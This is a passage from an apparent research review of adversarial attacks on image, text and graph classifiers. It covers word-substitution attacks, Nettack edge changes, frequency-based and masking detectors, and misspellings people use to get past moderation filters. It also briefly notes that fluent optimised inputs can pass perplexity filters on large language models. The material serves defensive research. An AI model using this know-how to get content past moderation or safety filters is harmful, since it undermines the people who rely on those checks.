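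Universal perturbations have to use directions shared across images, because the attack looks for one vector that works on many images. This requirement also seems to explain why they tolerate shifts and contain recognisable patches. Attacks on single images don't need the shared directions. The random vectors that fooled CaffeNet on 10% of images typically had less than 3% of their length inside the 100-dimensional space, so some attacks succeed almost entirely outside it. An attacker who computes a perturbation for one image can presumably do much better than a random vector while avoiding that space, though the perturbation would probably have to be longer than one from an unrestricted attack.

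Successful perturbations do not share a frequency range either. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation remains harmful after a filter removes either its high or its low frequencies, and on ImageNet, perturbations limited to low frequencies got past defences that had stopped ordinary attacks. The dataset and the training determine which frequencies are easiest for an attacker to use. A defender can make some of them harder to use, but the attacker then has reason to move to others.

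The same holds for masking and generation. The perturbations that reduced ResNet-50 to 0.0% accuracy had no content that another network could recognise, and changes to the background alone lowered the test networks' accuracy by 13 to 21 percentage points. A hidden trace of the object may still be necessary in attacks on the object itself. One could test this by preventing the attack from producing such a trace and checking whether it still succeeds within the same budget.

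## What do successful changes to text have in common?

An attack on an image changes pixel values, so researchers can study the direction of the perturbation and how fine its detail is. Replacing one word with another has no direction or fineness in that sense, so researchers who study text have instead asked whether successful changes exploit accidental patterns in the training data, favour rare or improbable words, or preserve the meaning. The question about meaning is partly one of definition, because a change that alters the correct answer isn't an adversarial perturbation.

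### One definition for words, genes and graphs

Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, propose a definition for any input made of separate symbols. They call $x'$ a synonymous adversarial example of $x$ if

$$f(x') = y' \quad \text{and} \quad d(x, x') \le c,$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $y'$ is the wrong class that the attacker wants, and $d$ measures how far the two inputs are from being equivalent. The researcher chooses $d$ and the limit $c$ to suit the data, and may combine several measures, each with its own limit. If $d$ is the max norm, this becomes the usual definition for images.

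Their search extends the greedy search that Yoo and colleagues tested. It is a beam search of width $b$, so it keeps the best $b$ altered versions at each step instead of only the best one. It stops when the score of the wrong class reaches 0.9, when it has replaced half the symbols, or when no permitted replacement remains. The text and gene experiments used a width of 1, which is the same as greedy search.

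For text, a substitute had to be the same part of speech as the original word and among its 20 nearest words in an embedding that places synonyms close together. For genes, the classifier had to distinguish real mouse exons (stretches of DNA that code for protein) from exons with half their nucleotides randomly replaced. Three nucleotides specify one amino acid, and several triplets often specify the same one, so the attack could swap triplets without changing the protein. For graphs, the attack only renumbered the vertices. The table gives some of Kuleshov and colleagues' results. An LSTM is a network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, and naive Bayes is a simple linear classifier.

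| Input | Classifier | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | Naive Bayes | 88.0% | 44.5% |
| Yelp reviews | LSTM | 94.7% | 33.2% |
| Spam emails | LSTM | 99.1% | 39.8% |
| Fake news | LSTM | 93.1% | 30.0% |
| Mouse genes | Naive Bayes | 88.5% | 8.7% |
| Mouse genes | LSTM | 94.6% | 8.9% |
| Protein graphs | Graph network | 65.4% | 30.1% |

The attack replaced about 10% of the words in a text, or 9% to 10% of the nucleotides in attacks on the gene LSTM. Random changes had almost no effect by comparison, leaving the Yelp LSTM's accuracy at 94.5%.

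The graph result is harder to interpret. The layer formula for graph networks doesn't depend on how the vertices are numbered, and every vertex here had the same features. Renumbering the vertices can therefore change the prediction only if a later stage of the network depends on their order. A designer could fix this by making that stage ignore order, and we can learn little from the result about attacks that add or delete edges.

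### Words that favour a class by chance

Kuleshov and colleagues attribute much of the weakness to what they call spurious tokens. Suppose "definitely" and "certainly" are equally common in positive and negative reviews, but in one training set "definitely" appears by chance more often in the positive ones. A classifier trained on that set will associate the word slightly with positive reviews. An attacker can then replace "certainly" with "definitely" to raise the positive score without changing the meaning.

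To see how often this happens, take a word that makes up the same fraction $p$ of the text in both classes. Naive Bayes doesn't know $p$ and has to estimate it from counts. The word's contribution to the positive score is

$$\delta = \log \frac{D_{l1}/D_1}{D_{l0}/D_0},$$

where $D_{l1}$ is the number of times the word appears in positive reviews, $D_1$ is the total number of words in those reviews, and $D_{l0}$ and $D_0$ are the same counts for negative ones. The correct value is zero. Kuleshov and colleagues call the word spurious if $\delta$ exceeds some threshold $\gamma$.

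The logarithm of an estimated frequency scatters around the true one with a variance of about $(1/p - 1)$ divided by the number of words counted. Since $\delta$ is the difference of two such logarithms, their variances add. If the training set has $D$ words, half in each class, the total is $(4/D)(1/p - 1)$. Kuleshov and colleagues use the smaller value

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{D}\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right),$$

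which is safe because they only want a lower bound. The distribution of $\delta$ is roughly normal, so with $V$ neutral words, each making up at most a fraction $p$ of the text, the expected number of spurious ones is at least

$$V\left(1 - \Phi(\gamma/\sigma)\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

For 50,000 neutral words, a training set of 1,000,000 words, $p = 0.0001$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, the bound gives at least 1,140 spurious words. A word at this frequency appears about 100 times, and a $\delta$ of 0.2 corresponds to 55 appearances in one class and 45 in the other. Then $\sigma$ is 0.1, so $\gamma/\sigma$ is 2 and $1 - \Phi(2)$ is 0.0228. The bound is loose because the true variance is four times as large, which raises the number to about 7,900. Even that is too low, because 50,000 words can't each make up one ten-thousandth of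 the text. They average at most 20 appearances each, and $\delta$ varies more for rarer words.

For an uncommon word that appears $n$ times, the standard deviation of $\delta$ is about $2/\sqrt{n}$. At 100 appearances this is 0.2, so a gap of 0.2 could easily arise by chance. At 10,000 appearances it is 0.02, so a gap of 0.2 would almost never arise by chance.

Small gaps are enough if the attacker can combine them. Suppose naive Bayes is 95% confident that a review is negative, which is a log-odds of about 3. Ten swaps that each add 0.3 to the positive score will flip the answer. If every word appears about 100 times and has ten neutral synonyms, roughly half of the neutral words have a synonym that adds at least this much. (The formula in the paper gives 79%, because it treats the ten possible gains as independent although they all share the original word.)

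All this assumes that the model's score follows the chance correlations. For naive Bayes that is true by construction, since $\delta$ is the weight. For neural networks, Kuleshov and colleagues point to their attack results, which show that word swaps fool networks but not that the new words had chance correlations. Comparing those words with the training counts would test this. The results also give some reason to doubt the assumption. Models trained on the same reviews should learn the same chance correlations, so examples that fool one should fool the others. But while the attacks cut the accuracy of the Yelp models they targeted to between 33% and 50%, the same examples left the other models at 78% to 91%.

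The gene results are a clearer exception. The naive Bayes gene classifier was trained on 100,000 sequences and used only 256 features, one for the count of each possible four-letter substring. Even if each sequence had contributed just ten substrings, an average feature would have appeared about 4,000 times, and a gap of 0.2 would be six standard deviations from zero. Chance can hardly explain why the attack brought this classifier down to 8.7%. Its weights must mostly reflect real differences between exons and scrambled sequences, which the attacker could reverse without changing the protein.

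Real differences matter in text too. Several published substitutions use everyday words. One replaces "great" with "fantastic", and both must occur thousands of times in the 560,000 Yelp training reviews. Kuleshov and colleagues acknowledge that a word may be associated with one class for a genuine reason, as "awfully" is because it has more than one use. They also attribute part of the weakness to the numerical embeddings that represent a network's input symbols. When they trained the gene LSTM on slightly perturbed embeddings, its accuracy under attack rose from 8.9% to 33.9%.

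### Rare words

If chance correlations matter, attackers should favour rare words, because the correlations of rare words vary the most. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern in attacks on RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, using film reviews from IMDb. It compared how often the original words and their substitutes occurred in the training set. With frequencies averaged on a log scale, an attack based on genetic search replaced words that occurred about 670 times with words that occurred about 40 times. For PWWS, a greedy attack, the averages were about 990 and about 80. The gap remained even without the substitutes that never occurred in the training set.

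But in the same study, a baseline that replaced random words with random synonyms produced the largest frequency gap of all on RoBERTa, from about 2,000 occurrences to 30. These random swaps rarely fooled the model, leaving it at 87.3% accuracy on IMDb, compared with 47.7% under the genetic attack and 41.0% under PWWS. The frequency gap probably arises because ordinary text consists mostly of common words, while a thesaurus lists many uncommon alternatives. Most of the preference for rare words therefore seems to come from the attacker's list of synonyms, whether or not the attack succeeds.

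A defender can still use the pattern. Mozes and colleagues built a detector that replaces each word below a chosen frequency with its most common synonym, then checks whether the model's confidence in its first answer has dropped by more than a set amount. In one of their examples, PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and RoBERTa's rating switched from positive to negative. The detector changed both words back, which restored the positive rating.

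On IMDb the detector caught 81.5% of the genetic attack's examples and 76.4% of those from PWWS, and wrongly flagged 9.3% of unaltered reviews. On SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, it caught 57.0% and 65.6% respectively, and wrongly flagged 11.4% of unaltered sentences. The best F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 91.4%, but this was for the simpler attack that the researchers had used to tune the detector. When false alarms were limited to 1% or 5%, the detector caught between 33.6% and 90.0% of the altered reviews on IMDb, depending on the attack and the limit.

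Later tests gave similar figures for attacks not designed to evade the detector. In *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the detector on news articles and film reviews with four classifiers, and measured F1 scores from 0.64 to 0.91 against PWWS and TextFooler. They left out attacks that misspell words because the detector was poor at finding synonyms for misspelt words.

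Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, let five attacks target the detector along with the classifier. The classifier was a convolutional network that sorts news articles, and they measured its accuracy after the detector had corrected the texts it flagged. When the attacks targeted only the classifier, accuracy was between 76% and 80%. When they also targeted the detector, accuracy fell to between 43% and 51%, not far above the 35% to 44% of the same network with no detector. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacker used common words instead of rare ones.

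Mozes and colleagues reported that, in preliminary experiments, attacks became much weaker when each substitute had to be as frequent as the word it replaced, which they attributed to the smaller choice of substitutes. An attacker who knows the detector is less restricted, because they can use a somewhat rarer word as long as it doesn't trigger the detector. The preference for rare words is therefore incidental, although avoiding them leaves the attacker with fewer substitutes.

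### Fragile and improbable text

Successful changes to text also tend to stop working when the text is further changed at random. Wang and colleagues took news articles altered by TextFooler and hid 40% of the words at random. This restored the correct answer for half of the altered articles, while accuracy on unaltered ones stayed above 90%. They infer that the substituted words depend on one another, so disturbing some of them weakens their combined effect.

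Zhang and colleagues use the same weakness but explain it differently. Their detector hides one word at a time, uses a masked language model (one trained to fill in missing words) to generate three replacements, and counts how often the classifier's output changes. Its F1 scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.985 on the news articles and film reviews, including against two attacks that alter spelling. In their account, altered text lies off the data manifold, the small region of possible inputs that natural text lies near, and the language model's replacements move it back.

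Successful changes may be fragile for a simpler reason. Standard text attacks stop as soon as the model's answer flips, which leaves the text just past the decision boundary, where almost any change can flip it back. Zhang and colleagues say that TextFooler is easy to detect because its examples stay close to the boundary. If this is the main cause, fragility is also incidental, because an attacker could keep going until the wrong answer is harder to reverse.

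Tests with attackers who know the defence gave better results here than they did for word frequency. Wang and colleagues built a detector that makes 25 copies of a text with random synonyms and compares the model's combined prediction for the copies with its prediction for the original. When the five attacks targeted the detector directly, accuracy stayed between 81% and 89%. They attribute this to the randomness, which gives the attacker a different answer at each query. An attacker who averaged over many random copies might get a clearer signal and do better.

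Successful changes do not have to make text improbable to a language model, at least not to a simple one. In their attacks on reviews and news, Kuleshov and colleagues used a model that predicts each word from the two before it, and required the altered text's probability to stay within a factor of about seven of the original's. The Yelp LSTM's accuracy still fell to 33.2%. A stronger language model might detect more of the changes.

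Much the same is true of large language models. When an automated search optimises inputs without regard to readability, they tend to be statistically unusual, often strings that no person would write, and a filter that measures improbability can catch many of them. Inputs that are also optimised for fluency are less unusual and can pass such a filter.

### Changes that people write

People have long altered words to get past moderation filters or for emphasis. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected over 600,000 altered spellings from 18 million sentences, mostly from datasets likely to contain abuse. People put capitals in the middle of a word ("democRATs"), break it up with hyphens, repeat letters, or spell it as it sounds ("republikan"). Le and colleagues say these variants typically keep a similar sound and meaning but change the spelling. Their collection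 can't confirm that pattern, because they found the variants by searching for words that sound alike and differ by only a few edits.

Machine-made misspellings only partly overlap with these. Le and colleagues generated variants of offensive words with several attacks and looked for them in real comments. TextBugger is an attack that imitates typing errors, and 51.6% of its variants appeared on Reddit, counting only spellings used by at least 50 people. Only 7.1% appeared in 34 million comments on news sites. For two other attacks, the figures were between 0% and 3.2%. Participants in a study also judged that the collected spellings preserved meaning better than TextBugger's and were harder to recognise as machine-made.

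A filter designed for one attack's typical changes may therefore miss the changes people make. VIPER, which replaces letters with accented ones, fooled RoBERTa on 99% to 100% of texts in three collections of abusive comments. When a filter first converted accented letters to plain ones, VIPER succeeded on only 5% to 17%. The human-written spellings still succeeded on 77% to 94% with the same filter, because they rarely depend on accents.

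People are less effective than the best algorithms at fooling models by replacing whole words. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which 43 crowdworkers tried to fool RoBERTa by replacing single words in film reviews. After each attempt, they saw the model's response, with the words that most affected it highlighted. They fooled the model on 86% of reviews when they could ignore meaning and grammar, but on 48.8% when they had to preserve both. TextFooler succeeded on 99.4% of the same reviews.

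Other people then rated the sentiment of the altered reviews. Only 58% of the successful human changes kept the original sentiment, compared with 82% to 93% for four algorithms. The crowdworkers therefore fooled the model while keeping the sentiment for only about 28% of the reviews. It seems that many of them changed the prediction by changing the sentiment, despite their instructions. However, they needed only about 11 queries on average, while some algorithms need thousands, and they introduced fewer grammatical errors than most of the algorithms.

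### Does the meaning survive?

The figures of 82% to 93% only concern the label, so they don't show that most machine-made changes preserve meaning. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) calls an altered text valid if it keeps the class of the original, and a review can stay negative while its content changes a good deal. Morris, Lifland and colleagues set a higher standard in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020). They showed people the original and altered texts together and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with an average of 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. The changes also introduced grammatical errors in 38% of cases. In one example, TextFooler turned a "riveting" and "romantic ride" into a "baffling" and "sappy motorbike".

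The ratings in Kuleshov and colleagues' study fall between these standards. People classified 93% of the original Yelp reviews correctly and 87% of the altered ones. When they compared 500 altered reviews with the originals, they gave 57% a similarity score of 4 or 5 out of 5, and 19% a score of 1 or 2. Some substitutions changed the facts. One replaced "Monday" with "Thursday" in a news story, and another changed the "worst" Thai food to the "largest", which removed the complaint that made the review negative.

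Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's rules until they matched people's judgements. They required substitutes to be closer in meaning and altered sentences to be more similar to the originals, and they added a grammar checker. The success rate dropped from over 80% to under 20%, so at least three quarters of the original successes depended on changes that the stricter rules exclude. Some of those changes may have been acceptable, since an automatic measure of similarity also rejects good paraphrases.

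Some attacks still succeeded under the stricter rules. In one, BERT rated a reviewer's advice to "skip the film" as negative, but rated it positive when "films" replaced "film", though no reader would take the altered sentence as praise. Changes like this are the best evidence of a real weakness in the model, but most of what researchers have measured about text attacks comes from the looser rules. Those rules make a preference for rare words much easier to find, because they accept "odoriferous" as a synonym for "sweet".

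## What do successful changes to graphs have in common?

Changing an edge alters only which nodes a graph network mixes together, so some researchers have studied the two nodes that the edge joins. Most of them report that attacks connect nodes that natural graphs rarely connect. Other researchers have treated the graph as one large matrix and studied which part of it an attack disturbs. Both approaches found clear patterns, but random changes to a graph would produce much of each pattern.

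### The homophily ratio

The homophily ratio measures how often linked nodes share a class. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, define it as

$$h = \frac{|\{(u,v) \in E : y_u = y_v\}|}{|E|},$$

where $E$ is the set of edges and $y_u$ is the class of node $u$. If edges ignored class altogether, and there were $|Y|$ classes of equal size, $h$ would be about $1/|Y|$. A graph is homophilous if its ratio is well above that value and heterophilous if it is well below.

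For example, in a graph of six papers, A, B and C might be about biology and D, E and F about physics. An edge joins every pair of papers in the same field, and another joins C to D. Six of the seven edges are within a field, so $h$ is 0.86. If an attacker adds an edge from A to F, only six of the eight edges are within a field, and $h$ falls to 0.75. The share of A's neighbours in its own field falls from 100% to 67%.

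We can learn little about an attack on a single node from the homophily ratio of a large graph as a whole, because one added edge barely changes it. Cora, a citation network that many of these studies use, has 5,069 edges and a ratio of 0.804, and one false edge lowers that ratio by less than 0.0002. But the average paper in Cora has only four edges, so a false edge added to it would be one of five.

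### Which edges do attacks change?

Much of the evidence comes from Nettack, a 2018 attack that targets one node at a time. The attacker knows the training labels but not the trained network, so Nettack chooses changes that fool a substitute network and relies on them transferring to the real one. Zhu and colleagues ran it on five graphs, with at most one edge changed per target. Three of the graphs are citation networks, FB100 is a social network, and Snap is a network of patents.

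They recorded whether each effective change added or deleted an edge, and whether it reduced homophily by linking nodes of different classes or unlinking nodes of the same class. They checked for reduced homophily twice, once using the true classes and once using the classes that a graph convolutional network predicted on the unaltered graph.

| Graph | Classes | Homophily ratio | Effective changes | Additions | Against homophily, true classes | Against homophily, predicted classes |
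|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 0.804 | 150 | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Pubmed | 3 | 0.802 | 153 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Citeseer | 6 | 0.736 | 121 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FB100 | 2 | 0.531 | 112 | 100% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Snap | 5 | 0.134 | 51 | 100% | 64.7% | 100% |

In the three homophilous graphs, only one of the 424 changes was a deletion, and every change worked against homophily. Zhu and colleagues measure effectiveness by the attack loss, which rises as the correct class's lead over its closest rival shrinks, so some of these changes may have narrowed the lead without producing a wrong answer.

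Random edges would also mostly link different classes. If classes are equal in size, two nodes picked at random belong to different classes 86% of the time with seven classes, 83% with six, and 67% with three. Nettack's 100% is clearly above these rates, but an edge between two classes is still weak evidence of an attack. Nettack's edges differ from random ones mostly in which nodes they connect.

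These nodes often have few links. In FB100 and Snap, almost all the nodes that Nettack connected to its targets had only one or two links, and none had more than five. *DeepInsight* (2021), a study of how to detect such attacks, also found that Nettack tends to link targets to nodes with few links. But in Polblogs, a dense network of political blogs, it found that Nettack instead tended to give the target more neighbours in common with other nodes. *DeepInsight* attributes this to a shortage of suitable nodes with few links. Density can't be the whole reason, though, because FB100 is denser than Polblogs and Nettack still found nodes with few links there.

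### Why does a false neighbour do more harm than a lost one?

Suppose a graph network takes a plain average of a paper's features and those of its neighbours, with each biology paper contributing +1 and each physics paper −1. A biology paper with three biology neighbours and one physics neighbour then scores (1 + 3 − 1)/5, or 0.6. If an attacker deletes a biology neighbour, the score falls to 2/4, or 0.5. If the attacker adds a physics neighbour instead, it falls to 2/6, or 0.33.

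Both changes reduce the sum by one. Deleting a neighbour also leaves fewer papers in the average, which partly offsets the loss, whereas adding one leaves more and moves the score further towards zero. If all of a paper's neighbours are in its own field, deleting one has no effect, because the remaining papers still average 1.

In this simple model, either three additions or three deletions bring the score to zero, so averaging explains only part of the preference for additions. The attacker's choice of nodes probably matters more. Deletion can remove only what existing neighbours contribute, and once they are all gone the network uses only the node's own features. An attacker who adds edges can search thousands of nodes for the one with the most misleading features, and can keep adding more edges.

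The preference for low-degree nodes has a similar explanation. A graph convolutional network gives more weight to neighbours with fewer links. When it updates node $i$, it multiplies the features of neighbour $j$ by $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the numbers of links at the two nodes, counting one link from each node to itself. If the target has four neighbours before the attack, a new neighbour that previously had one link receives a weight of $1/\sqrt{6 \times 3}$, or 0.24. A new neighbour that previously had 20 links receives only 0.09. A network that averaged its neighbours equally would remove this incentive, so the preference for low-degree nodes depends on the model under attack.

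Zhu and colleagues also measured how many changes a network can provably withstand. They used randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of a graph and takes a vote. On Cora, the smoothed graph convolutional network could withstand 1.75 deletions per correctly classified node on average, but only 0.06 additions. Part of this gap comes from the method. Voting over copies with many deletions gives stronger guarantees against deletions, and the method deleted each existing edge with probability 0.4 but added each missing one with probability 0.001.

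### When must an attack reduce homophily?

The table shows what one attack did. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, any effective single change to a homophilous graph has to work against homophily. Their theorem gives every node the features

$$x_v = p \cdot \mathrm{onehot}(y_v) + \frac{1-p}{|Y|} \cdot \mathbf{1},$$

so a node's features are a blurred copy of its class label, and $p$ sets how clear the copy is. The notation $\mathrm{onehot}(y_v)$ means a list with a 1 in the position of the node's class and zeros elsewhere, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. A fraction $h$ of each node's neighbours share its class, and the rest are spread evenly over the other classes. The nodes around the target all have the same degree. The network has two layers and no nonlinear function, and each layer averages every node with its neighbours. The attacker makes one change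 after training.

In this setting, a change raises the attack loss only if it adds a connection between classes or removes one within a class. For this model, a successful change must therefore work against homophily, but that is not enough, because many edges between classes do no harm. Changes to the target's own edges also do more harm than changes further away.

The theorem doesn't rule out changes that work only in combination. It also assumes that all nodes of one class look identical, which isn't true of real nodes. A biology paper full of physics vocabulary could cause the network to misclassify a neighbouring biology paper, even though the edge joins two nodes of the same class.

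A second theorem covers heterophilous graphs, where the result depends on the degrees of the target and of the node at the other end of the changed edge, which Zhu and colleagues call the gambit. If either node has few links, a change must still make the graph more heterophilous to raise the loss. If both have many links and $h$ is low enough, it must instead make the graph more homophilous.

The reversal happens because the network mixes features twice. After the first layer, a well-connected node in a heterophilous graph mostly carries the features of other classes, because its neighbours belong to them. In a two-class graph where every edge crosses between classes, a biology paper with many links has mostly physics features after one layer. Linking it to a target biology paper then adds those misleading features to the target's average in the second layer. A paper with few links still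 carries a large share of its own features, so linking it to the target is misleading only if the two belong to different classes.

The thresholds show how restrictive the reversal is. For a target of degree $d$ and a gambit of degree $d_a$, it requires $d > |Y| - 2$ and

$$d_a \ge \frac{(d+2)(|Y|-1)}{d-|Y|+2}, \qquad h < \frac{d_a(d-|Y|+2)-(d+2)(|Y|-1)}{(d+1)\,|Y|\,d_a}.$$

With five classes and a target of degree 10, the gambit needs at least seven links. If the gambit has 20 links, $h$ must also be below 0.084. Snap has five classes and an $h$ of 0.134. If every node in Snap had that $h$, the target would need at least 12 links before any gambit could meet the condition on $h$, but the average node has about five. The theorem therefore predicts that most of the effective changes in Snap link nodes of different classes.

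### Do attacks reverse the pattern in heterophilous graphs?

In *GJDNet*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a simpler rule, that attacks invert the local pattern in both homophilous and heterophilous graphs. They link dissimilar nodes where similar ones usually connect, and similar nodes where dissimilar ones usually connect. The two studies agree about homophilous graphs, but Zhu and colleagues conclude that effective attacks on heterophilous graphs mostly increase heterophily.

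Part of the disagreement comes from whether "similar" means having the same true class or the same predicted class. All 51 effective changes in Snap linked nodes with different predicted classes, but about 35% linked nodes with the same true class. Only 13% of Snap's original edges do that, so Nettack's additions made the graph slightly more homophilous by true class. This matches the rule Cui and colleagues propose, but the same changes fit the opposite rule when similarity is judged by predicted class.

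The network's predictions are a better guide to what an attack exploits, because a node causes errors through how the network interprets its features. But they describe the graph itself poorly, since the graph convolutional network classified only 27% of test nodes correctly in Snap and 54% in FB100, which has two classes.

Cui and colleagues use a third measure, the similarity of the features at the two ends of an edge. They also study a different attack, Min-Max, which is designed to raise the loss over the whole graph instead of fooling one node. In their accuracy tests, it changes up to 25% of the edges. An attacker targeting the whole graph has more reason to alter edges between well-connected nodes, where the second theorem allows the direction to reverse.

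Their heterophilous graphs also differ, and include Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin, small networks of university web pages in five classes. On the measure they report, only 6% to 16% of edges join pages of the same class. An edge between two random nodes would do so about 20% of the time if the classes were equal in size, so even random additions would tend to make these graphs more homophilous. Some of the inversion may therefore be unrelated to what makes an attack succeed. The two studies differ in attack, measure and graphs, so the size of each effect remains unclear. One could separate the effects by running both attacks on the same graphs and comparing each attack's edges with random ones by true class, predicted class and features.

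### Where does an attack appear in the spectrum?

The second way to look for a pattern starts from the adjacency matrix, which has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where two nodes are linked and a 0 elsewhere. Like an image channel, it can be split into simple patterns whose weights are its singular values. In *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020) compared the singular values of graphs before and after Nettack. The attack mainly changed the small ones and left the large ones nearly the same. According to *GARNET* (2022), earlier work found the same for Metattack, which lowers accuracy over a whole graph.

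Entezari and colleagues call Nettack a high-rank attack, but the changes themselves have very low rank. Adding an undirected edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ changes the adjacency matrix by

$$\delta A = e_i e_j^\top + e_j e_i^\top,$$

where $e_i$ is a column with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. This matrix has only two nonzero entries, its rank is two, and its two nonzero singular values are both 1. Even $n$ changes that all involve the same target have a combined rank of two, with both singular values equal to $\sqrt{n}$. Nettack's usual budget is the target's degree plus two, so a target with four links allows six changes and a value of 2.45. "High-rank" here refers to the position of the affected singular values in a list sorted from largest to smallest.

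The effect's position near the end of this list is unsurprising. To a first approximation, a new edge between $i$ and $j$ changes a singular value by at most $2|u_i u_j|$, where $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the two nodes' entries in the corresponding pattern. If a pattern were spread evenly over the 2,110 nodes of Citeseer, the change would be about 0.001. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) observes that in practice the leading patterns usually have a few large entries, but an edge between ordinary nodes, whose entries are small, still hardly changes the singular values.

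A random edge between the same kinds of nodes also has rank two and leaves the large singular values nearly unchanged. The spectral observation therefore separates small local changes from the broad structure of a graph, but not harmful changes from harmless ones.

Entezari and colleagues also tested whether an attack could work through the large singular values. Their attack, LowBlow, takes Nettack's changes and replaces their leading singular values and patterns with those of the original graph. On Citeseer, it reduced the share of target nodes that a retrained graph convolutional network classified correctly from 83% to 5%, while Nettack reduced it to 2%. Rebuilding a matrix this way generally produces fractions instead of ones and zeros, so LowBlow doesn't obviously correspond to a set of added and deleted edges. But it shows that changes elsewhere in the spectrum can fool the network.

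LowBlow changed the degrees of the best-connected nodes, and it failed a statistical test of whether the graph's degree distribution had stayed the same. When Entezari and colleagues kept only changes that preserved the distribution, the attack again affected the small singular values. They conclude that attacks must be high-rank to go unnoticed.

That conclusion is too strong. The test's threshold rejects 95% of pairs of samples that come from the same distribution, so failing it is weak evidence that anyone would notice the attack. The result also depends on a rule about degrees that a real attacker may not have to follow. The spectral pattern is partly imposed by the budget and partly incidental to Nettack, and neither experiment shows that it is necessary.

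### An attack that barely changes homophily

A recent attack seems at first to show that successful changes need not reduce homophily either. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BadGraph, which uses a large language model to attack graphs whose nodes carry text. For each target node, the language model deletes the link to the most closely related neighbour and adds a link to the least related of five candidates. It then rewrites the target's title to suggest the new neighbour's class.

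On Arxiv, a network of research papers, the attack reduced accuracy on 1,000 target nodes from 64.6% to 22.9%. The average homophily of the edges barely changed, going from 0.8184 to 0.8182. Chen and colleagues present this as evidence that the attack is hard to notice.

The small budget almost guarantees that average homophily will barely change. Two changes for each of 1,000 targets amount to only 0.17% of the graph's 1,166,243 edges. Even if every deleted edge had counted fully towards homophily and every added edge not at all, the average would have fallen by only 0.0009. The rewritten titles can also affect the average, because the measure takes account of the text, but only about 1% of the edges touch a target.

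Changing a single link can noticeably lower homophily around its target. The average paper in this graph has about 14 links. If 11 of them lead to related papers, swapping one of those for an unrelated paper lowers the share of related papers from 79% to 71%. BadGraph instructs the language model to make the kind of change that the first theorem describes, so the attack is not a counterexample to the claim that successful changes reduce homophily locally.

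In this experiment, changing the papers' titles reduced the classifier's accuracy more than changing the edges did. The classifier was itself a language model, DeepSeek-V3, which read the titles and a description of the papers' links. Its accuracy fell to 44.3% when Chen and colleagues changed only the titles, and to 55.6% when they changed only the edges. On a graph convolutional network that used simple word counts, the changes to edges reduced accuracy from 65.4% to 61.3%, and the full attack reduced it to 58.6%.

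To test whether an attack needs to link dissimilar nodes, one would forbid those links and check whether the attack still works within the same budget. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* places a restriction of this kind on Nettack when attacking a defence that removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features, limiting it to edges that the defence would keep.

### When does a changed edge alter the correct answer?

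Attacks are usually assumed to leave the correct answer unchanged. This seems safe in a citation network, because a false citation doesn't turn a biology paper into a physics paper. It is less safe when the class describes a node's position among other nodes, such as the community it belongs to, because adding enough links may change that community.

Changing a graph may give good reason to choose a different class for a paper even when its true class stays the same. Suppose papers belong to two equally common fields, 80% of links join papers in the same field, and each link is independent evidence. Each biology neighbour then multiplies the odds that a paper is about biology by 0.8/0.2, or 4, so two give odds of 16 to 1. If the paper's title also favours biology by 10 to 1, the combined odds are 160 to 1.

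One false link to a physics paper reduces this to 40 to 1, so a classifier that then predicts "physics" is making a clear mistake. But Nettack is usually allowed four changes for this paper. Four false links to physics papers divide the original odds by 256, which leaves physics slightly ahead. Even the best possible classifier would then predict "physics", unless it had some reason to discount the links.

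Zhu and colleagues also found that Nettack, with as many changes as the target had edges, reduced a graph convolutional network's accuracy on Citeseer targets from 72.8% to 20.6%. A simple network that ignored the edges classified 70.6% of the same kind of targets correctly. The features therefore still indicated the right class in most cases, but a classifier that relied on the edges could reasonably have chosen the class they indicated instead. This makes attacks that change one edge better evidence of a fault in the model, at least when they change its answer and not just its confidence.

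## Which properties hold across images, text and graphs?

Fine detail is specific to images, rare words to text, and links between dissimilar nodes to graphs. Two studies ran the same kind of attack on several kinds of data and found that the method worked across them, but neither measured whether the successful changes resembled one another.

### One attack method for three kinds of data

Most attacks search for a new perturbation for every input. Bose, Cianflone and Hamilton (2019), in *Generalizable Adversarial Attacks with Latent Variable Perturbation Modeling*, instead trained a network to generate them. An encoder reads the input $x$ and outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution, from which the method draws a short list of numbers, the code $z$. A decoder turns $z$ into a perturbation $\delta$, and a combination function merges $\delta$ with $x$ to give the altered input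 $x'$. Training minimises

$$\max\Big(s(x', y) - \max_{y' \neq y} s(x', y'),\ 0\Big),$$

where $s$ is the attacked model's score for a class and $y$ is the correct one. This term reaches zero once a wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one. A similarity function adds a penalty for large changes, and another penalty keeps the codes spread out.

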